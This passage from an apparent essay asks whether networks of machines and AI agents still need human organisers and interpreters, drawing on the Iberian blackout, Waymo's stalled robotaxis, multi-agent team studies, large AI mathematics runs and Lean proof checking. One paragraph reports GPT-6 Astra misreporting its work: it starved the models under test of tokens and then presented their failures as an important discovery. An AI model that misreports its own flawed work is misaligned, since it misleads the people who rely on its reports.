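| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, cuts out |
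| 12:44 | Restoration begins |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is back |
| About 4:00 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is back |

Only 27 seconds passed between the loss of the transformer and the loss of the last link. Protective devices disconnect a generator when the voltage gets too high for it. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Emergency programs in both countries cut off customers automatically, as designed. But their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and cutting off customers doesn't lower the voltage.

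Control room operators had tools that might have helped, but they couldn't use them in time. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and reconnecting them required a decision and manual switching. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, had also called for more thermal power plants to help control the voltage, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). Portugal had agreed to take less Spanish power, but not before 12:45.

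This failure fits Simondon's view that machines work together only if their margins suit one another. Spain let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, while the limit in most of Europe was 420. Some generators had to stay connected only up to that same 435 kilovolts, and others disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Power Magazine reports that the investigators found no single cause, and that none of the weaknesses would have brought the system down alone. Each device protected its own generator, and nobody had made sure that the settings worked together.

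This is decent evidence that someone or something has to match the margins. It is weaker evidence that a human organiser has to be on duty, because the matching had to happen months earlier. The investigators recommended that grid operators check the protection settings and put the shunt reactors under automatic control. People or software could do the checking.

Restoration depended much more on people. Operators used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power to build small islands of working grid, which they then joined together. Power from France and Morocco helped. Several islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. Telephone failures at some generating and distribution companies also slowed the work. By 7:00 a.m. on 29 April, 99.95% of Spanish demand was being met again, according to Red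 Eléctrica (2025).

### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The worker is then a human in the loop in the narrow sense. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

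Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

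According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

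KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. Such an arrangement can quickly become overloaded, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one operator serves 40 cars and takes 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 120 an hour. If each car sends two requests per hour of driving, the operator gets at most 80 an hour and keeps up. If a power cut doubles the rate, 40 moving cars would send 160 an hour. A queue builds until only 30 cars are still moving, when requests fall to the 120 an hour that the operator can answer. The other ten are stopped in the road, each waiting about five minutes for an answer.

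*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The people who could have ordered the cars away were as hard to reach as those who answered the cars. Emergency dispatchers rang the company's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was higher. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

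Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, although the rule that a car must wait for an answer was part of the system's design. The rule is sensible when a single car needs help, but it works badly when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, because it relies on requests arriving more or less independently.

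Waymo responded by removing people from most of these decisions. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and sudden surges in requests set off an alert. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This may well be an improvement, but the stoppage figures don't measure how many collisions the confirmations prevented. If they prevented some, Waymo has given up a little safety at each junction to keep its fleet moving.

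### Who did which job

| Role | Amazon | Iberian grid | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser | The Planner and Enactors, then engineers once these had jammed | Automatic controls, together with operators who switched lines and reactors | Fleet software, then staff who recalled the cars |
| Interpreter | DNS, which turns names into addresses; engineers who worked out what the errors meant | Operators who read the voltages and oscillations | Remote workers who judged a junction for the car |
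| Supervisor | Monitoring programs and engineers | Protective devices and operators | Waymo's operations staff, with dispatchers and firefighters filling in |
| Authority | AWS | Grid operators, within limits set by regulators | Waymo and the state regulators |

The Amazon case is the clearest evidence that a network doesn't need a human organiser day to day, since its address records had changed constantly without anyone approving each change. The grid is a mixed case and can't count as a network that ran without human organisers, because its operators were rearranging lines and exports minutes before the collapse. In San Francisco, people organised the withdrawal of the cars that software had been driving.

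Authority was less clear in practice than the table suggests. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told reporters that he rang Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads. Waymo complied, but the state holds most of the power to regulate it. Firefighters had no authority over the fleet either, yet they had to move a car that was blocking the way to the burning substation. A state law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law requires a human who can take orders from outside, but not one who approves each manoeuvre.

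### Does repair have to be human?

People restarted the system in all three cases, but this offers limited support for Simondon's weaker claim because the cases are a biased sample. Companies and investigators write long reports about failures that the automation couldn't fix, but not about each time a cluster manager replaces a dead computer. AWS notes that the automation behind its outage was built to recover from a wide variety of problems. We therefore can't use three famous breakdowns to estimate what share of repairs needs a person.

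The remedies are also evidence against a permanent human role. The blackout investigators want automatic switching where operators had been too slow, and Waymo wants fewer confirmations. AWS is adding tests of the recovery process that its engineers had to improvise. In each case, people used what they had learned to give a machine some of their own work, which is what we would expect if the human role is temporary.

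Still, automation may keep creating new kinds of failure. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system could survive losing one, but this also made it possible for two of them to collide. More automation may therefore leave people with fewer breakdowns but stranger ones, for which nobody has written a procedure. The engineers who restarted the lease manager had to work out what was happening, keep trying after several measures failed, and avoid making things worse. Ordinary automation in 2025 couldn't do that, which is the best evidence in these cases that the networks of the time needed people.

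Ashby's argument requires a repairer outside the system that has gone wrong, but that repairer need not be a person. The Amazon case shows why an outside repairer matters, since the Enactors couldn't correct a state that blocked all of them. The engineers could, partly because their reasoning didn't depend on DynamoDB. Yet they weren't fully independent, because some of their tools had failed with it, just as the telephones failed in Spain and Portugal. An AI system that could diagnose unfamiliar faults would also meet the requirement if it ran on separate computers, with its own power and its own connection to the machines. If it had run in the same data centre and found its database through the same address record, it would also have failed at 11:48.

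## Whether teams of AI agents organise themselves

Routers and cluster managers follow procedures that people wrote for faults they expected. A team of AI agents has to divide work that nobody has divided before and rearrange it when something goes wrong, which is much closer to the job Simondon reserved for a human.

### How an orchestrator runs a team

Suppose an analyst asks a team of agents whether a proposed merger makes sense. The request usually goes to an orchestrator, which is itself a language model with tools for starting other agents. It then works roughly like this:

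1. **Split the goal.** The orchestrator breaks the question into parts, such as what regulators might object to, what the companies' official filings show and how the merger would affect operations.
2. **Assign the parts.** It starts a sub-agent for each one.
3. **Pass on context.** It writes each sub-agent a brief, for example saying which years' accounts to use.
4. **Check the results.** It compares the reports that come back, and may find two different figures for the same debt.
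5. **Reassign failures.** It returns the faulty part with a correction, or gives it to a new agent.
6. **Combine and stop.** It writes the answer once the parts are good enough.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a team in which an orchestrator splits merger research among sub-agents. They point out that a single agent keeps its whole history in one record, while a team has to compress that history into messages. If the orchestrator doesn't mention that one company changed its accounting year, a sub-agent may have no reason to ask about it.

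Commercial products already work like this. Anthropic's research tool, Claude Science, has a coordinating agent that can start others. R&D World reports that a separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before returning the results.

Agents can also coordinate as equals, exchanging drafts and objections in rounds until they agree. This avoids relying on one agent's plan, but the number of pairs that could talk grows faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. An orchestrator needs only one link to each agent, though every message then has to pass through it.

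### An orchestrator or a team of equals

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the amount of computing that the single agent had to itself. The table gives average success rates on five of their six sets of tasks.

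| Task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Team of equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial questions had parts that agents could research separately, but the Minecraft tasks did not. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, and it used much of its budget on messages about this three-step job.

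Across all six sets, teams of equals succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and orchestrated teams 46.3%. Agents that worked in parallel without communicating succeeded 37.0% of the time. Teams that coordinated did much better than those that didn't, but having one agent in charge made little difference on average.

The same study reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams without communication and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams without communication failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, so the teams failed roughly 1.2 times as often.

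Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in the web research task. For all three companies' models, orchestrated teams did better when a weaker model directed stronger sub-agents than when a stronger model directed weaker ones. Organising may have been the easier job there, although one set of tasks is thin evidence.

The models are now more than a year old, and no team had more than nine agents. Kim and colleagues expected that in teams of more than three or four, each agent would have too few tokens (words or pieces of words) left to reason well. That conclusion depends on a fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A company that can pay for more tokens faces a much looser limit on team size.

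*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested teams of up to 256 agents in more than 25,000 runs. In the best arrangement, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one read the finished work of those before it, chose its own role, and could decide to contribute nothing. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 0.875 for quality, compared with 0.767 when one agent assigned all the roles. In a pilot with a weaker model, the fixed order scored 0.724, while agents that all chose their roles at once scored 0.503, largely because they duplicated one another's roles.

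So these agents divided up the work better than their coordinator did. But the coordinator planned only once, before the others worked in parallel, so unlike the merger orchestrator, it couldn't check results or reassign failed tasks. The tasks were mostly plans and reviews, such as a plan for migrating a company's security system. Another language model graded them, and a plan that scores well may still fail in practice.

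Dochkina writes that an orchestra of beginners "plays better with a conductor than without one". Simondon made the same comparison but didn't limit it to beginners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did slightly better when they could organise freely than when they had fixed roles (0.594 against 0.574), while the weaker GLM-5 agents did worse (0.519 against 0.574). If the need for an organiser depends on the agents' skill, it doesn't hold for machines in general. However, a person chose the turn-taking rule, which affected the results more than the choice among strong models did.

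### Why teams of agents fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published the best-known study of how multi-agent systems fail. They collected records of seven popular systems working on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the human annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect). The published collection has since grown to 1,642 records, most of which a language model labelled.

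In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from flaws in specification and system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from agents failing to coordinate, for example by ignoring one another's messages. The rest were failures to check the result properly or to stop at the right time.

The 42% figure makes it harder to use the study as evidence for a human organiser. People had written the roles and stopping rules, so some of these failures came from bad human organising. The agents caused others, since the category also includes violations of clear instructions. The study shows that these systems were badly organised, but it didn't test whether a person coordinating the same agents would have done better.

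Cemri and colleagues thought that better models alone wouldn't solve the problem, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). That is true of human organisations and seems likely to be true of agents. It is a reason to organise agents better, but a capable model might be able to do that too. A simpler remedy is to use one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

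Agents working as peers also have trouble coordinating. *CooperBench* (2026) tested five models as coding partners and found that letting them talk didn't improve their coordination. Suppose one agent promises to add a delivery date to each order, and its partner writes code that sorts orders by that date. If the first agent never adds the date, the partner's code fails even though the two communicated well. *CooperBench* calls this a failure of commitment. In other cases, agents never exchanged the information they needed, or ignored what a partner had said it was doing.

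A human manager might catch the missing date by asking whether it was done. *AECP* (2026) proposes giving that job to a protocol that records each commitment and checks the code against it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a harder case, in which several programmers each send an agent to work on the same code and each agent knows only its own programmer's request. Somebody must still decide when the agents act, what they can see, how they communicate and how to merge their changes. In this study, the experimenters set these rules.

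*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Cemri's records, that autonomous AI structurally requires human judgement. It matches the three groups of failures to three places for a check: the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs between agents, and the test of the final result. This is a useful guide to where checks belong, but it doesn't establish that a person has to do each one, because another program could check a handoff, as in *AECP*.

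Machine checkers miss some faults. *MASIF* (2026) assembled 1,828 records, 1,048 of them selected from Cemri's collection, and used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for faulty steps in each one. Two people then audited 45 of the records and found 21 more faults in 11 of them. Only five of the 21 had been found by both people independently, so the human auditors missed faults too.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

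In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the run went:

1. On 1 September staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and a few others.
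2. They divided the agents into groups that could communicate internally, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.
4. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and told them about the related result.
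5. Staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.
6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents reached the solution. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

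Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions fit. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, about 270 per agent, which is more than any person could have coordinated. But people decided what to work on and redirected the run twice.

OpenAI's account includes little about how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, which is the part that matters most for Simondon's claim. Most of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of agents never exchanged a direct message, so they can't have talked as a simple team of equals. The group must have had some structure or a shared place to post results. OpenAI may have designed that structure, or the agents may have developed it.

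The origin of the method is also disputed. The proof relies on an outside force applied to the fluid, an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his unpublished progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted the same method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, and that the agents found the method themselves. However, staff had given some groups of agents versions of the problem that already allowed an outside force.

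Humans set the budget. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes, about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, would cost about $6.5 million. Because the budget was so large, the limit of three or four agents in Kim's experiments didn't apply.

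### The search for a new enzyme

Two weeks later Anthropic announced a smaller run that is in one respect better evidence of self-organisation. Its agents searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found a family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a long row of repeated DNA that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

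Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that the agents, starting from one prompt, narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the finding for human review.

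Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its model Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares such statements with the company's technical report. According to the report, 949 agent sessions searched for 21.5 hours "without human intervention", but in the analysis that followed, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

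Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues in Copenhagen for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

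*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* supports part of that suspicion. In this technical report, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that they chose reverse transcriptases as their test case. This pointed the agents at the right kind of enzyme but left them nearly 200,000 to sort through. The main dispute is whether the prompt contained anything more specific, and the length of the run can't show whether it did.

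In another Anthropic project, agents designed proteins to bind to chosen targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports minimal human involvement beyond the information in the initial prompt. But that prompt was roughly 16,000 words long, or about 50 paperback pages, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. By writing a protocol that long, people had done much of an organiser's work before the agents started.

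| Who chose... | Navier–Stokes | DNA search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | OpenAI's staff, who listed several and later picked one | Anthropic's scientists, who picked the enzyme family |
| The method | The agents, on OpenAI's account, with ideas that staff passed between groups | The agents, within a process that people set up |
| The budget | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| The stopping point | The prize problem's official wording, which fixed what would count as a solution | The search ended in reports to human reviewers, who decided what to pursue |

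If "permanent organiser" means a person who is present throughout, as a conductor is, the DNA search counts against Simondon. Hundreds of agents narrowed down their candidates for most of a day with nobody directing them. The work was easy to divide, since one agent can examine an enzyme without waiting for another. The Navier–Stokes run was larger and harder, but it is weaker evidence against him because people stepped in.

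### Work that has no answer key

A computer can check a proof, and biologists could check what the DNA search found. An organiser often has neither kind of check and must judge whether a piece of work is good enough to build on. The research group Epoch AI tests this kind of judgement by giving models tasks that its own staff do, then grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees.

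*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in November 2026. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault in any system that has to check results and send back bad ones.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A supervisor who looked at the setup would have raised the token limit and run the experiment again.

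These tests had models do a colleague's work rather than run a team, so they are only indirect evidence about orchestrators. The results are also changing fast. The leading models met 65% of Epoch's criteria in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because a model could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

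### What has moved up to people

Within a run, AI agents now split up the work, assign it, pass on context and combine the results. They do this well when the parts are separate and badly when each step depends on the last. They have taken over checking and reassigning work less completely. Agents can keep correcting one another for days when a proof checker or software test can show whether something works, but people are still better at noticing that an experiment was set up wrongly.

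People now mostly make decisions about whole runs: which problem is worth the money, how to word it, which groups to expand and which results to follow up. Wiener expected roughly this when he described machines mastering one level of a game after another while people kept to the levels above. That boundary isn't fixed. When OpenAI's staff wanted to carry ideas from one group of agents to another, they had Codex pull the ideas together.

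The most consequential organising decision in either run was to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff made it after seeing an encouraging result on a related problem. An orchestrator with the same information might have done the same, but we can't tell from this run because nobody gave one the chance. Staff may have kept the decision because they had better judgement than the agents, or because the computers and the money were OpenAI's. If the reason was ownership, they were exercising authority, and a better orchestrator would give them no reason to hand the decision over.

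## Whether machines need a human interpreter

Simondon also called the human a "living interpreter" among the machines. An interpreter can be someone who translates, like a hospital interpreter who turns a doctor's English into Polish so that the patient can answer. It can also be someone who explains what something means, like a radiologist who says that the grey line on an X-ray is an old fracture and needs no treatment. Machines might translate for one another and still need a person to explain what the information means.

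### Translating between machines

Most machines exchange data under standards that people agreed in advance. Without one, a British supplier's program might write the delivery date 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026, which an American warehouse's program would read as 4 March. Under the international standard for dates, both programs write 2026-04-03. A common standard also saves work, because each program needs only one translator, however many other programs it exchanges data with.

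A standard fails when somebody doesn't follow it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one program gave the push from the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, so the second program underestimated the push by a factor of about 4.45. The specification required metric units, and the numbers arrived intact. Human interpreters didn't prevent the loss either. Some navigators had noticed discrepancies, but nobody traced them to the units in time.

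A language model can connect two machines that share no standard. Suppose the automated warehouse buys forklifts from a second maker. The old ones report their position in metres from the loading dock, and the new ones in millimetres from the north-east corner. A coding agent could connect the new forklifts to the fleet software like this:

1. Read the manual and a sample of the new forklift's messages.
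2. Send a harmless request, such as one for the battery level, and use any error message to correct the format.
3. Write code that converts the new positions to metres from the dock.
4. Move one empty forklift by a metre and check that the fleet software also shows a metre.

The fourth step would catch the kind of mistake that destroyed the orbiter, even if the manual left out the units. From then on, the connecting code translates the messages, and the agent has nothing to do until the maker changes them. The agent is much like the person who tunes Simondon's oscillators and then leaves.

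### Protocols for agents

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Connecting ten applications to 50 tools could require as many as 500 separate connectors, but 60 are enough if they all support the protocol. The program that offers the tools sends the application a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the exact form that the inputs must take. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and sends a request, and the program returns the result.

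Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and follow its status, which may be working, completed, failed or waiting for more input. Neither agent has to reveal its tools or internal workings.

The two protocols can work together. The warehouse's purchasing agent might find a haulier's agent by its card and use Agent2Agent to request a lorry for Friday. The haulier's agent searches its own booking system through the Model Context Protocol, then requests the load's weight. The purchasing agent looks up the weight in the stock records and replies, without anyone at either company having to translate.

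These protocols specify the format of an exchange but leave the model to interpret much of its meaning. For example, the model has to work out from a tool's description whether "cancel" will cancel one booking or the whole contract, and a careless or dishonest description can mislead it. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol recommend that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but that person acts as a supervisor, and the machines could exchange data just as well without them.

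Machines no longer need Simondon's "living interpreter" for translation, at least when their software has documentation and an agent can test it safely. Disagreements about meaning are harder to hand over to agents. Suppose the haulier's software counts a pallet as delivered when it reaches the gate, and the warehouse's software counts it when somebody signs. The agents may well notice the mismatch, but the definition determines who pays for a pallet that disappears between the gate and the signature, and the two companies will want to settle that themselves.

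### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematics is a good test of whether people have to say what results mean. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so we can see what is left for an interpreter to do.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check this by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show how Cole found the factors, why the number has them, or why anybody cared. People cared partly because the French scholar Marin Mersenne had listed the number as prime in 1644. Someone can therefore check a result without understanding it or being able to judge whether it matters.

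Lean, the language in which OpenAI's model wrote out the Navier–Stokes proof, can certify much longer arguments. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the rules, but it contains no account of what the theorem is about or why the proof works.

People have also used Lean to certify a proof they didn't fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that put it into Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

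The weak point is the statement of the theorem. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a successful check can still certify the wrong theorem if somebody translated the mathematician's claim badly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

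That error would soon be noticed, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Machines can find some of these mistakes, for example by trying small numbers or by translating the Lean statement back into English and comparing it with the original. But the comparison depends on what the person who posed the problem meant, and that person is usually the best judge of it. People therefore still have work to do as interpreters, although they may have to do it only once for each problem.

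### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

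About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside it could easily have thought so. Somebody had to read both the paper and the code to notice the difference.

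OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code.

Some proofs are now too long for anyone to understand by reading them from beginning to end. Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The writer's own computer ran out of memory while compiling it, so Anthropic lent the writer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

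Even the statement of a theorem can be too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The crucial definitions in the theorem's statement take up around 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The Xena writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic definitions. The machine's success in proving the theorem is better evidence that the definitions are right than any human reading of them, presumably because a mistake in one of the groups would probably have made the list false and so impossible to prove.

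Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results that AI produces. The mathematicians' statement and OpenAI's plan both suggest that mathematicians still have work to do after a proof is certified.

### What people add to an AI's proof

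On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A telephone company faces this problem when it chooses which of many possible cables to lay to connect a thousand towns as cheaply as possible. The new algorithm runs in linear time, so if the number of possible cables doubles, the work roughly doubles. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to do this using random choices, but for decades nobody could prove it possible without them.

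The computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", Scott Aaronson reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. By verifying, simplifying and clarifying its ideas, the three interpreted them as a radiologist interprets a scan.

How much people add varies from paper to paper. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper about choosing a tree of connections that doesn't overload any one link. The human authors simplified the algorithm, replaced one of its parts and connected a second result to earlier research.

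People did more in *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026). The authors had already shown how to find nearly all of a certain number of trees in a network, for example 90 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra suggested that they could find all 100 and outlined an approach. The authors studied the outline, then developed a proof with a substantially different structure, which is good evidence that they understood the problem and hadn't just checked the AI's answer.

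This shows that people still do much of the explaining, but it doesn't show that machines can't. We usually judge whether students understand a proof by asking them to shorten it, say which assumptions it needs or adapt it to a new problem, and we could give an AI the same exercises. In these papers, people checked the AI's work and AI also checked theirs. ChatGPT helped check the human authors' proofs in the Nash-Williams–Tutte paper.

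People are probably harder to replace in judging what matters. The spanning-tree result was important because researchers had wanted it for decades, and OpenAI gave its model problems that mathematicians had left open. Models also struggled to pick out the key findings in Epoch AI's research tasks. That weakness may disappear, and a model might become very good at predicting which theorems mathematicians will use. Even then, whether a theorem matters would depend partly on what somebody wants to know or build.

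The human authors also answer for the results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments its AI generated. Taking responsibility is part of authority. People can take responsibility for a proof they understand poorly, but their assurance is then less reassuring.

### Does meaning depend on people?

Some philosophers think a machine's output gets its meaning only when people use it. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) argue that a language model produces text that has the form of knowledge. In their view, whether anyone should accept the text depends on the people and institutions that interpret it, test it and answer for its consequences.

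In their example, two doctors use the same model. One consults it directly. The other uses a system that shows passages from an accredited guideline separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources and requires the doctor to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model may be equally accurate for both, but a colleague can trace and challenge only the second doctor's note.

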